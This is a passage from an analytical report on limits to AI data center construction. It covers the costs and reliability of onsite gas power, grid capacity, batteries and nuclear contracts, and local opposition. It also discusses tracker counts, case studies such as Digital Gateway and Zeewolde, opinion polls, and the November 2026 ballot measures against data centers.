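At the 40% efficiency the IEA assumes, a gas turbine burns about 8.5 million British thermal units (MBtu) of gas to generate one megawatt-hour of electricity. That gas costs $34 at an American price of $4 per MBtu, and $102 at Europe's 2025 average of about $12. The IEA estimates that onsite gas power in Europe costs $190 to $300 per megawatt-hour, including the turbines and spare capacity. European industry pays an average of about $150 per megawatt-hour for grid electricity.

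Even a sharp rise in gas prices would add little to the cost of an AI data center. If European gas went up by another $4, a 500 MW site running at 70% of its capacity would pay about $105 million more a year. That is less than 3% of the $4 billion its owner would write off each year on a $20 billion site. Physical shortages are a greater danger because the site can't run without gas. Several Asian and European countries responded to the crisis by burning more coal, and Pakistan and Bangladesh had to conserve fuel.

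Few developers outside the United States were relying on onsite gas in any case, with plans for only around 13 GW in April. The crisis will probably push importing countries further toward renewables, nuclear power and coal, but Evans (2026) reports in Carbon Brief that the WEO's main scenarios are similar to last year's. The IEA nevertheless stresses the "profound uncertainty" that the crisis has created.

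### Onsite gas plants

In April, the IEA counted 5.6 GW of onsite gas plants under construction for data centers, more than 70 GW in development and another 21 GW proposed. Construction had begun on about 6% of the total. The agency's range for 2030 is 15 to 27 GW, but it estimates that these plants could serve 9 to 20 GW of data center demand because part of each plant's capacity is spare.

Turbine orders suggest the lower half of the range is more likely. Customers in the United States ordered about 54 GW of gas turbines in 2025, and the IEA could link around 10% directly to data centers. Three years of data center orders at that rate would provide about 16 GW. The upper half is still possible because orders have grown since then, and piston engines and fuel cells may add capacity.

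The IEA also says onsite plants could cover 6% to 13% of the growth in American data center capacity by 2030. That is hard to reconcile with its other figures, since 13% of the 48 GW it expects is only about 6 GW. A possible explanation is that many of the plants will end up as backup at sites that also have a grid connection.

The largest data center to rely mainly on onsite power, in Tennessee, started with more than 400 MW of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025, then scaled them down after it obtained a 150 MW grid connection and added 150 MW of batteries. Onsite gas lets such a site start operating before it has a grid connection, but the site still needs the grid.

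A data center without a grid connection needs many spare turbines. Suppose a 1 GW data center uses 100 MW turbines that fail independently and are each available 95% of the time. The chance that ten turbines are all working at a given moment is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The same kind of calculation gives how much of each year the site would have fewer than ten working turbines.

| Turbines installed | Total capacity | Time short of full power each year |
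|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 GW | About 3,500 hours |
| 13 | 1.3 GW | About 27 hours |
| 14 | 1.4 GW | Nearly 4 hours |
| 15 | 1.5 GW | About half an hour |

If each turbine is available only 85% of the time, even fifteen turbines would leave the site short of power for nearly 150 hours a year. The IEA reports that actual turbine availability ranges from 85% to 95%, which accounts for much of the spread in its estimate of 30% to 70% spare capacity.

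Spare gas turbines do not help if the only gas pipeline fails. The developer can install turbines that also burn liquid fuel and store that fuel on site, or add diesel generators, but both options require storage tanks and more equipment. In some regions, existing pipelines also lack the capacity to supply another large customer.

Air permits add delay. In the United States, a developer needs one before building a large gas plant, and normally has to show how much nitrogen oxide and other pollution the turbines will emit. Regulators may require catalysts to reduce these emissions, and the rules are stricter where the air already fails health standards. This is a practical problem for AI sites because many are close to towns. Of the 21 large American sites the IEA studied by satellite, 19 are within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people. Where limits on noise and pollution are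 strict, some developers choose fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it.

Onsite power from turbines that are available 85% of the time costs about $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour in the United States, while large customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. At $200, a 1 GW site running at 70% of capacity would pay about $860 million more a year than at the $60 grid price.

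That equals less than six weeks of the $8 billion a year that the owner of a 1 GW AI site would write off. A company that already has its chips would gain from onsite gas if it let the site open even two months sooner. The IEA doubts that onsite gas is reliably faster, given the wait for turbines and permits, and this is a stronger objection than the price.

### Fast swings in AI power use

A region with plenty of power plants can still have trouble supplying AI data centers because their demand can change quickly. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause together to exchange data, so power use rises and falls. The IEA cites one group of AI servers whose demand jumped from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second.

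A gas turbine cannot follow such a jump. A typical turbine based on an aircraft engine takes about five minutes to reach full output after starting, and can then change its output by half its capacity each minute. A 50 MW turbine would need almost a minute to add the same 24 MW. On the grid, many generators share the change, but repeated swings from a large site can still disturb the voltage for nearby customers. Grid operators have begun to limit how quickly large customers may change their demand.

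Engineers combine several methods to smooth swings in power demand. Capacitors, which store small amounts of electricity and release it almost instantly, smooth the fastest changes, and batteries cover changes that last from seconds to minutes. Software can also keep the chips busy with useless calculations during pauses, which steadies demand but wastes electricity. Capacitors and batteries add equipment to every site, and China has about 99% of the manufacturing capacity for the most common type of grid storage battery. The swings therefore make AI data centers more dependent on equipment suppliers, but they are unlikely to stop many projects because the technology to smooth them already exists.

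### Batteries and nuclear contracts

Batteries that can run for longer than the few minutes needed to start a backup generator could also help the grid when demand peaks. The IEA expects data centers to have 20 to 25 GW of these batteries by 2030, up from about 5 GW in 2025. The United States would have 10 to 12 GW of that, compared with more than 90 GW of large batteries connected directly to its grid.

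Technology companies have also signed contracts for nuclear and geothermal power, most of which will deliver little new electricity before 2030.

| Source | Capacity | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| Susquehanna nuclear plant, for Amazon | Up to 1.9 GW | Plant already running |
| Three Mile Island Unit 1, for Microsoft | 835 MW | Restart planned for 2027 |
| Small modular reactors, for various companies | 45 GW | First ones around 2030 |
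| Next-generation geothermal | 150 MW in Meta's agreement with Sage Geosystems | First commercial project of any company in 2026 or 2027 |

The contract for Susquehanna gives Amazon a dependable supplier but adds no power to the region. If the plant's output goes to data centers, other customers have to get their electricity elsewhere. Restarting the closed reactor at Three Mile Island will add supply to PJM's territory, but its 835 MW would cover only about an eighth of the shortfall from the December 2025 auction.

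Small modular reactors are nuclear plants that manufacturers hope to build largely in factories. Their planned capacity for data centers rose from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW a year later, but the agreements behind it are mostly informal and lack firm financing. If all 45 GW ran 90% of the time, they would produce about 355 TWh a year. The IEA expects nuclear generation for data centers to rise by only about 45 TWh by 2030, so its forecast includes very little from these reactors. Contracts with existing nuclear plants are much firmer and totaled 7.1 GW from 2024 to early 2026.

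### Whether existing plants are enough

Some analysts argue that generation is short mostly during a few hours of the year. The IEA found that today's power systems have room for all the data centers it expects through 2035 if those centers could reduce their demand for 0.1% to 1% of the year, or 9 to 88 hours. The Duke University study of flexible connections reached a similar result for the United States.

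Both studies calculate how much flexibility the grid would need, not how much data centers can offer. *Data centres for grids*, published in October 2026 by the energy think tank Ember, estimates that only 3% of data center capacity is available for moving computing work to other hours or places. In a region with 20 GW of data centers, that would be 0.6 GW. Ember had little direct data and took its assumptions from other research, so the true share could be well above 3%. But operators that rent out space often can't see what their customers' servers are doing, and their contracts may penalize interruptions.

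Ember sees more potential in onsite generation, which lets a data center stop drawing power from the grid for a few hours while its servers keep working. Batteries can do the same on a hot evening when demand peaks for three or four hours. They are much less useful in a cold spell of several days, because they run down and the grid has little spare power to recharge them. Backup generators can run longer if they have enough fuel and their air permits allow it.

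Texas provides some evidence against a general shortage. It has no capacity auction, so expected shortages should show up in the price of electricity for future delivery. In March 2026, those prices were roughly flat through 2030. Traders apparently expected new solar farms, wind farms and batteries to keep pace with demand, or doubted that many of the proposed data centers would open. The prices are an imperfect guide because few people trade electricity so far ahead, and the Texas queue has grown much longer since then.

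The evidence that generation is the main limit is strong in PJM, where the shortfall grew even with prices at the cap, but much weaker for the world as a whole, since most grids have spare capacity outside their peak hours. In PJM, a data center could open without new power plants if it had generators that could run through a long cold spell. A data center that requires uninterrupted grid power would add to the shortfall until new plants open, and a developer who orders a gas turbine now is unlikely to have the plant running before the end of 2030.

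## Projects blocked or delayed by local opposition

A developer that has reserved equipment and found a source of power still needs permission to build, and residents can object at several points in that process. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, reports that community opposition stopped 16 data center projects in the United States in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Such counts are fairly good evidence that opposition has grown, but much weaker evidence of how much capacity it has removed, because most trackers publish dollar values instead of gigawatts and rarely record what the developers did next.

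### How residents stop or slow a project

Developers often choose farmland, where zoning rules usually don't allow data centers, so they have to ask the local government to rezone it. In most American counties and cities, an appointed planning commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and an elected board or council then decides. In Fort Worth, Texas, for example, the zoning commission narrowly voted against a $750 million project in July 2024, but the city council approved its zoning two months later. The case appears in Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, the first report from a tracking project run by the AI security company 10a Labs.

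Residents have the best chance of blocking a data center when it needs rezoning, because elected officials have wide discretion over rezoning and will face the same voters at the next election. If the zoning already allows a data center, officials usually have to approve any plan that meets the written rules. DC Blox withdrew a 50 MW project near Richmond, Virginia, in 2024 and later proposed a smaller building on a part of the site that needed no rezoning.

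Either side can appeal a planning decision. In Santa Clara, California, the planning commission rejected a data center in March 2024, but the developer appealed to the city council, which approved it in August.

Opponents who sue over a data center usually have to show that officials broke a rule, for example by giving too little notice of a hearing or skipping an environmental review. Courts rarely rule on whether the project is a good idea. If opponents win, the developer may have to seek approval again, perhaps from a less friendly board. A lawsuit can help opponents even before the final ruling, since lenders are reluctant to finance buildings that a judge might stop. In Warrenton, Virginia, a court order in one of three lawsuits held up an Amazon data center for at least a year.

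Large sites may also need permits to pump groundwater, discharge used cooling water, and run diesel generators or gas turbines. Regulators generally have to take public comments, and opponents can challenge the final permit. A regulator can't refuse an air permit because the neighbors dislike the buildings, but a developer that changes its design to satisfy the regulator may have to repeat part of the review. Data centers with their own power plants are the most exposed to these delays. Residents who fail to block the buildings can still oppose the substation and power lines, as they did at Starwood Capital's Plaza 500 project in Northern Virginia.

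Opponents have also replaced officials who supported data centers. Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials in June 2023 for supporting a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled the project the next month. In Warrenton, Virginia, every council member who had backed the Amazon data center had lost their seat by November 2024.

Many developers withdraw before a formal decision. They may hold only an option on the land, and in many places a refusal bars them from reapplying for about a year. *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (Smolaks, 2026), an analysis for the Uptime Institute, finds that cancellations usually come at the land or zoning stage, before physical investment. Asya Walters of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, however, argues that communities can stop a $10 billion project because operators incur huge costs before they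 have permission (reported in The News International, *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects*, 2026). The two views are compatible if most of the early money goes on design, studies and deposits, much of which a developer can lose before construction starts.

### What the trackers count

Data Center Watch calls a project "blocked" when local authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws in response to opposition. It calls a project "delayed" when opposition, a longer review, a temporary refusal or a lawsuit disrupts the original timetable and the developer is still seeking approval. If the developer revives a blocked project, the group reclassifies it as delayed. Delays have no minimum length, so a delay of a few months counts the same as one of several years.

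Heatmap Pro, the data service of the climate news site Heatmap, and Relae, a climate services company formerly called Carbon Direct, both count cancellations. Data Center Watch's total for 2025 comes from Fortune (2026), and the later figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The Heatmap figures come from Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026), and Relae's dollar estimate comes from McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

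| Tracker | Period | US projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | Two years to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion |
| | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion |
| | First quarter of 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| | Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro, canceled | 2024 | 6 | Not given |
| | 2025 | 25 | At least 4.7 GW |
| Relae, canceled | Third quarter of 2025 | 7 | Not given |
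| | Third quarter of 2026 | 16 | $64 billion |

The first and last rows both show $64 billion, but the first figure mostly covers delayed projects and the last covers cancellations in a single quarter. Construction Dive's summary of Relae's data puts all projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 at $271 million, which must be an error, presumably for $271 billion.

Opposition clearly grew from 2024 to early 2026, but the trend within 2026 is less certain. Data Center Watch's count fell by 40% between the first and second quarters. Heatmap counted more than 20 cancellations in the first quarter, according to Fortune, and Relae counted 16 in the third. The two trackers may differ on individual projects, but their figures for 2025 are similar. Heatmap's 25 cancellations that year average about six a quarter, and Relae found seven in the third quarter of 2025. On this evidence, opponents are stopping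 projects two to three times as fast as in 2025, but the rate may have leveled off since the spring.

The number of opposition groups known to Data Center Watch followed the same pattern, rising from 142 in March 2025 to 396 at the end of that year. It reached 833 by the end of March 2026 (Fortune, 2026), but only ten more were found in the next quarter. Growth may have slowed because Data Center Watch had already found groups in 49 of the 50 states.

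Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects in Relae's latest count. They formally refused seven and blocked the other four by banning data centers through zoning. Developers withdrew the remaining five.

Much less data is available outside the United States. The research firm STL Partners estimates that opposition has disrupted about $42 billion of data center investment in Europe, The News International reports. The European Data Center Monitor found more than 70 projects that opponents had blocked or curtailed between January and April 2026, roughly as many as in all of 2025. STL Partners puts the American total at $77 billion, while Data Center Watch reports $130 billion for a single quarter. The gap suggests that the totals depend heavily on which delays each organization counts.

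### Converting dollars into gigawatts

The best published figure for lost capacity is Heatmap's 4.7 GW for 2025, or about 190 MW per canceled project. If the 16 projects in Relae's latest count averaged the same size, they would total about 3 GW.

The $64 billion value of the projects stopped in the third quarter gives a wider range for their capacity. At the IEA's cost of $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, which includes computers, they would total only 1.3 to 1.6 GW. But developers' announced prices often seem to leave out the chips. Province Group's 300 MW project in Midlothian, Virginia, was priced at $3 billion and DC Blox's original 50 MW plan at $500 million, which both come to $10 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the stopped projects would total more than 6 GW.

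At the same price, Data Center Watch's totals would equal about 13 GW for the first quarter of 2026 and 7 GW for the second. Most of that capacity was probably delayed, since only about 20 of the 75 projects in the first quarter seem to have been cancelled.

Even at 3 GW a quarter, cancellations would total 12 GW a year, more than the roughly 10 GW a year that the IEA expects the United States to add. Some of the canceled projects would have failed anyway and others have ready replacements, so opposition isn't necessarily halving the buildout.

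### Problems with the totals

A few very large projects account for most of the dollar totals. In Data Center Watch's first report, the blocked projects are worth about $18 billion, including $14 billion for one proposal by the developer Tract near Buckeye, Arizona. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar project in the same area three months later, after securing the mayor's support. Data Center Watch counts a new proposal on a different site as a separate project, so the $14 billion stays in the blocked total. Without it, the total would be less than $4 billion over two years.

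The individual values are also hard to compare. The $79 million listed for the Santa Clara data center is what the developer paid for the property, which is a poor guide to the cost of the finished building. Three other projects, including two of Amazon's, have no published value and so add nothing to the total. Some errors therefore raise the total and others lower it.

Opposition may not be the main cause of every cancellation. In July 2026, the developer Diode dropped a data center near Cedar Creek Lake in East Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a volunteer group had gathered thousands of signatures against it. But Diode also mentioned infrastructure availability, and the Office of the Texas Governor's *East Texas Data Center Withdraws After Falling Short Of Governor Abbott’s Standards* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to the governor's requirements. A tracker has to assign one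 cause to a decision that may have had three. Data Center Watch itself warns that blaming delays on opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape."

Shortages and bad planning delay far more capacity than opposition from residents does. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) describes a report by the data firm Sightline Climate, which found that up to half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could be late. Up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction, but the firm's database contained only nine canceled projects. SemiAnalysis thinks such warnings are exaggerated because many of the late projects were at an early stage and never had realistic opening dates. It still found some delays, including one involving a permit dispute at a site that STACK Infrastructure is developing for Oracle.

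The companies that run the trackers also benefit if developers worry about opposition, which gives them a reason to emphasize it. 10a Labs and Heatmap sell their detailed data, and Relae advises companies. This does not make their counts wrong, and the agreement between Heatmap and Relae for 2025 is reassuring.

Data Center Watch found that the 45 projects in its second-quarter count were more than half of the large projects it had begun tracking in that period. This share probably overstates how often developers meet serious resistance, because the group searches local news, petitions and social media, where contested projects are easiest to find. Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* says nearly 100 projects faced some opposition in 2025. According to Gizmodo, Heatmap also estimates that about 40% of projects facing sustained opposition are canceled.

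The cancellation rate is lower when measured against a much larger list of projects. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, matched 2,191 projects to local policy records. Cancellations at the 2026 pace of 16 to 20 a quarter would amount to about 3% of that list a year. Miklian also found that counties with no recorded opposition tended to have less local media, and suggests that news coverage makes residents aware of projects in time to resist them. The trackers may also miss some opposition in these counties, since protests leave fewer records where there is no newspaper.

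Trackers cannot count projects that developers never propose. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes local governments that restricted data centers before anyone had applied to build one. A developer that avoids these places because of the restrictions leaves no cancellation to record. If this becomes common, cancellations could fall even as the effect of opposition grows.

### What became of contested projects

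No one appears to have systematically tracked where developers went after their projects were refused, or how much of the lost capacity they built elsewhere. The best substitute is the project notes in Data Center Watch's first report, and later news reports give the outcome of the largest of those projects.

| Project | Setback | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Tract, near Buckeye, Arizona, $14 billion | Developer withdrew in May 2024 | Similar project announced nearby in August 2024 |
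| DC Blox, near Richmond, Virginia, 50 MW | Developer withdrew in November 2024 | Building a third of the size proposed on the same site in February 2025 |
| Province Group, Midlothian, Virginia, 300 MW | County deferred it in July 2024 | County approved it by 3 votes to 2 in October 2024 |
| GI Partners, Santa Clara, California | City commission refused it in March 2024 | City council approved it in August 2024 |
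| Digital Gateway, Virginia, $24.7 billion | Residents sued over the 2023 approval | Developers gave up in 2026 |

Four of the ten delayed projects in that report (Midlothian, Santa Clara, Fort Worth and Plaza 500) won a local approval in 2024 after an earlier setback. Two of the six blocked projects returned in some form within months. Diode Ventures lost a $1.5 billion project in Peculiar, Missouri, in 2024, when the town removed data centers from its zoning code. It seems to be the same Diode that later withdrew from Cedar Creek Lake, which would mean residents have stopped it in two states.

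These cases predate the surge in opposition. A developer rejected in 2024 could usually find a neighboring county that had hardly thought about data centers. That is harder now, so the share of rejected projects that are later revived may have fallen.

### Digital Gateway, Virginia

Opponents' largest known victory was against the Prince William Digital Gateway, which would have put 37 data centers on 2,100 acres beside a Civil War battlefield, about 30 miles from Washington. The project was priced at $24.7 billion, which suggests a capacity of around 2.5 GW if each gigawatt costs $10 billion. Residents objected to the noise, the strain on the grid and the damage to a historic landscape.

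The county board approved the rezoning in December 2023 after a 27-hour meeting. Residents and the American Battlefield Trust sued. A judge dismissed one lawsuit in October 2024, but another court invalidated the zoning changes. The Virginia Court of Appeals upheld that ruling in spring 2026, finding that the county had not given enough public notice before the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Developer Drops Plans to Build World's Largest Data Center Campus* (2026). The developers, QTS and Compass, then abandoned the project, five years after it began. The county had spent more than $1.7 million defending it, according to the University of Florida.

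The county had approved the site, but lawsuits overturned the approval. Lifton (2026), in *Doomed from the start*, written for the local-government data company GatherGov, instead blames the project's failure on a poor choice of site and infrastructure problems that the developers couldn't fix. The location did make the project vulnerable, because it gave a national preservation group a reason to join the lawsuits. The developers could have applied again with proper notice. They didn't, which suggests they no longer expected to win the vote or no longer thought the site was worth the wait.

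### La Osa, Arizona

The developer of the La Osa energy center in Pinal County, Arizona, first proposed up to 59 data center buildings with gas-fired generation and batteries. It then cut the plan to 11 buildings with total demand of up to 1 GW and a 500 MW gas plant. Opponents worried about groundwater in an area with an already stressed aquifer. They also objected to air pollution, noise, and industrial buildings in the desert near Ironwood Forest National Monument.

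The developer shrank the project by 80% and offered to pay for the energy infrastructure and to use no more than 600 acre-feet of fresh water a year, or about 2 million liters a day. The county supervisors rejected the rezoning anyway, by 4 votes to 1 on 26 August 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Hart. The smaller project was still as large as a big power station, so residents may have seen the original plan as an opening bid.

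### Saline Township, Michigan

A $16 billion data center in Saline Township, near Ann Arbor, went ahead after the developer made concessions. Related Digital planned the 1.4 GW site for Oracle and OpenAI. The township board refused to rezone the farmland in September 2025, and the developer and landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township had little money for a long case and settled within weeks.

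Under the settlement, the developer agreed to limit noise, use closed-loop cooling and preserve farmland around the site. It also promised about $14 million for fire departments, farmland protection and community projects. Fortune reports that construction began within weeks of the vote against the project, and cites this as an example of companies overriding a community's wishes.

The concessions cost the developer $14 million, less than 0.1% of the project's price. They probably made it easier for the board to settle, but it settled mainly because it faced the threat of losing in court. A large county with its own lawyers might have held out for much longer.

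### Zeewolde, the Netherlands

Meta planned a data center on 166 hectares of farmland at Zeewolde that would have been the largest in the Netherlands. Meta expected it to use 1,380 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 0.16 GW. Opponents objected to the loss of farmland and to one company using so much of the country's renewable electricity.

A Dutch town council approved Meta's plan for a data center in December 2021. In local elections in March 2022, a party that opposed the data center won the most seats. The Dutch Senate asked the national government, which owned part of the land, not to cooperate with the sale for the time being. Meta paused the project that month and abandoned it in July 2022.

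The council's approval was not enough because Meta still needed land from the national government, which was under political pressure. Developers in the United States more often buy their sites from private owners, who have good reason to sell.

### Johor and Seoul

Residents of Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, protested over water in February 2026. Johor has become one of Southeast Asia's main data center hubs, partly because Singapore restricted new sites. Many cooling systems evaporate water, so a cluster of data centers can compete with homes for the same supply even if each site has its permits. No public figure seems to exist for how much capacity the protests delayed, if any. The protests matter because they took place in a fast-growing market where governments have welcomed the industry.

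Residents of Seoul's Geumcheon district want officials to revoke a data center's building permit, and by mid-August they had been protesting for 172 days. In July, officials announced that proposed sites would need the consent of most residents within 200 meters, The News International reports. In a dense city, that rule could let the residents of a few apartment blocks veto a project. Developers could avoid the rule by building on industrial estates where nobody lives within 200 meters, so it will probably affect where data centers are built more than how many are built.

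### What developers offer in return

Taxes are usually the largest local benefit, since a finished data center employs few people for its size. Suppose a county of 20,000 households values a site at $5 billion and taxes it at 1% a year. It would collect $50 million a year, or $2,500 per household. An 80% tax break to attract the developer would reduce that to $500 per household. The tax break that helps a county win the project therefore weakens the best argument for accepting it. Data Center Watch found that Republican officials often object to data centers for this reason.

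Some companies have responded by giving up tax breaks. In January 2026, Microsoft promised not to ask for local property tax reductions, to pay enough for electricity to keep its data centers from raising residents' bills, and to replenish more water than it uses. Paying for grid upgrades addresses a common complaint, but residents have to trust regulators to enforce Microsoft's promise because they can't easily check how a utility divides the cost of a new power line.

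Cooling systems that save water can raise other objections. A closed-loop system circulates the same water past the servers, and fans blow outside air over radiators to remove the heat. The system evaporates little or no water, but it generally needs more electricity in hot weather, and the fans can be noisy.

San Marcos, Texas, rejected a proposed $1.5 billion data center campus in early 2026. The campus could have drawn 2.5 times the city's peak electricity load, and assurances about water did not persuade the drought-prone community. More than 100 residents spoke against the project and only a handful in favor, according to Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion*.

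Nobody seems to have compared similar projects with and without these offers to test which ones work. Individual cases suggest that location matters more than payment. La Osa's developer offered a lot and still lost by a wide margin. Tract found support by moving its project closer to an airport and talking to the authorities first, and DC Blox moved its building farther from homes, behind a storage facility. But this evidence overrepresents failures, because a concession that satisfies the neighbors early may never be reported.

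Developers are starting to consider local opposition when choosing sites. Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* describes a service from Milldam that searches social media and reactions to earlier developments for signs of entrenched opposition, so that clients can avoid those places. This should save developers some expensive defeats, but it will also push more of them toward the same few welcoming counties, where they will compete for the same substations and may provoke opposition there too.

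## Polls, votes and laws on new data centers

Fewer counties welcomed data centers in late 2026 than a year earlier. In recent polls, 60% to 75% of Americans opposed a data center in their area. On 3 November, voters in ten states sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. New York and Texas have paused new projects, although the pauses are short and other laws are meant to speed up construction.

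### Polls on a data center nearby

The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked 3,200 Americans what they thought of building "a new data center in your local area" for AI. About 66% opposed it, 45% of them strongly, and fewer than one in five favored it.

In March 2026, Gallup asked about AI data centers in the same wording it uses for nuclear power plants. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% opposed a data center in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear plant. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

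The table compares Gallup's result with two surveys in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* and a Heatmap Pro poll in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | People asked | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February to March | US adults | 49% | 21% |
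| Gallup | 2 to 18 March | US adults | 71% | About 25% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June to 19 July | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% | 14% |
| Heatmap Pro | Mid-August | 2,045 registered voters | 75% | Not given |

The 22-point gap between the two spring polls comes mostly from their different answer choices. The Annenberg center lets people say they neither support nor oppose a data center, and a quarter did so in the summer. Among those who took a side, about 70% were opposed in its spring survey and about 74% in Gallup's. By July the share reached 81% in the Annenberg survey, so opposition has grown even after accounting for the different answer choices. Heatmap Pro found that strong support fell from 13% to 4% in a year.

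These are all American polls. For the Netherlands, Malaysia and South Korea, the evidence of local opinion comes from protests and election results, which show that some residents care a great deal but not how many agree with them.

### Views of data centers in general

Americans are a little less hostile to data centers in general than to one nearby. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* describes an Economist/YouGov poll in which 60% opposed a data center in their community and 48% thought new data centers were bad for the country. Only 22% thought they were good for the country, about the same as the 24% who would support one nearby. On these figures, most people who oppose a local data center also oppose building them elsewhere, although Gallup describes the public mood as "not in my backyard".

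The largest of the polls is by the Pew Research Center, which surveyed 10,548 adults between 20 July and 9 August. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) compares the results with those of a January survey.

| Share who say data centers are mostly bad for | January 2026 | August 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | 19 points |
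| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 points |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | 12 points |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | 9 points |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 9 points |

Worry that data centers harm the quality of life nearby became much more common in about half a year. Jobs and taxes remain the industry's best arguments, since at most about a quarter of Americans think data centers are bad for either.

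Many people hold these views without knowing much about data centers. In January, about a fifth or more were unsure how data centers affect each of the five areas (Pew Research Center, 2026). In a June poll, few people claimed to know a lot about them (CBS News, *More oppose than favor data centers in their area*). These opinions could still change, but so far they have moved against the industry as people heard more.

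### The reasons people give

In April, Gallup asked people to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned data centers' use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five had concerns about local quality of life, such as traffic or wanting the land used for something else, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. According to RealClearPolling, 14% objected mainly to AI itself. Supporters talked mostly about the economy, and 55% mentioned jobs.

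Some pollsters think distrust of AI matters more than these answers suggest. *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, presents an August survey of 2,007 adults by the polling company Public First. Seb Wride, the company's head of research, argues that growing opposition reflects concern about AI in general, not only about water and energy.

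The Annenberg surveys are good evidence that distrust of AI doesn't explain the recent rise in opposition. In the summer, 39% of Americans expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years, statistically unchanged from 42% in the spring, while opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points. Heavy AI users were also about as likely to oppose a data center (60%) as people who never used AI (64%). Distrust of AI may still explain why some people were opposed to begin with, and developers can't win those people over by making data centers quieter.

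### Parties and regions

Democrats are more opposed than Republicans, but majorities of both parties oppose having a data center nearby. The Annenberg center found that 69% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents were opposed. In Gallup's poll, 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were strongly opposed. Heatmap Pro found that Republican opponents outnumbered Republican supporters by 43 percentage points.

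Developers therefore can't avoid opposition by choosing Republican counties. Opposition in Gallup's poll was also higher in the Midwest (76%) and the South (75%) than in the East (68%) and the West (63%). Developers want to build many data centers in Texas and Virginia, which are in the South, and in Ohio, which is in the Midwest.

None of these polls can be used to predict how many projects will stop. Opponents were stopping roughly 3% of known American projects a year when most of the public already opposed having a data center nearby. People who tell pollsters they are strongly opposed may never go to a hearing, and most of them live where nobody has proposed a data center. Polls are more useful for judging how politicians will behave. A council member who votes for a data center now takes a bigger risk than one who did so in 2024.

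### The November ballot measures

A ballot measure is stronger evidence than a poll because the result often binds the local government. The elections site Ballotpedia counted 41 local measures on 3 November and published the results in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans on data centers | 5 | Approved |
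| Partial bans | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratoria | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Non-binding statements against data centers | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statements in favor | 7 | Defeated |
| Approvals for particular sites or companies | 6 | Defeated |
| Extra review of large developments in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Defeated |

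Harwood was the only place where the industry won. Six local votes earlier in the year had also gone against data centers. Ohio held 21 of the November votes and Illinois held seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

The lopsided results partly reflect where the votes took place. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), written for a lobbying firm, gives a September count in which residents had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot by petition. People collect signatures where they are already angry about a data center, so a vote in a randomly chosen town would probably be closer. Still, selection alone can't easily explain 40 wins out of 41, especially as some of the questions came from local governments.

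The measures probably cover little planned capacity, though no one has published a total in gigawatts. Nine were advisory, and most of the others apply to a single small city, village or township. Many of the bans apply only to data centers above 25 MW, so they would block a 500 MW AI campus but allow a small data center for local businesses. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day. The votes with the most direct effect were on specific sites, such as four rezonings that voters rejected in Wilmington, Ohio.

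A statewide ban would matter far more. Campaigners in Ohio wanted to amend the state constitution to ban data centers above 25 MW but failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by 1 July. They are now aiming for November 2027. Trapnell reports that a Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction. That suggests the amendment could win if it reaches the ballot, though some people who want a pause may not want a permanent ban.

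A proposed Massachusetts law would require two-thirds of local voters to approve a data center before it could get a local permit. The proposal could not appear on the ballot before November 2028. Three more local votes were due in December 2026, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

### Data centers in the midterm elections

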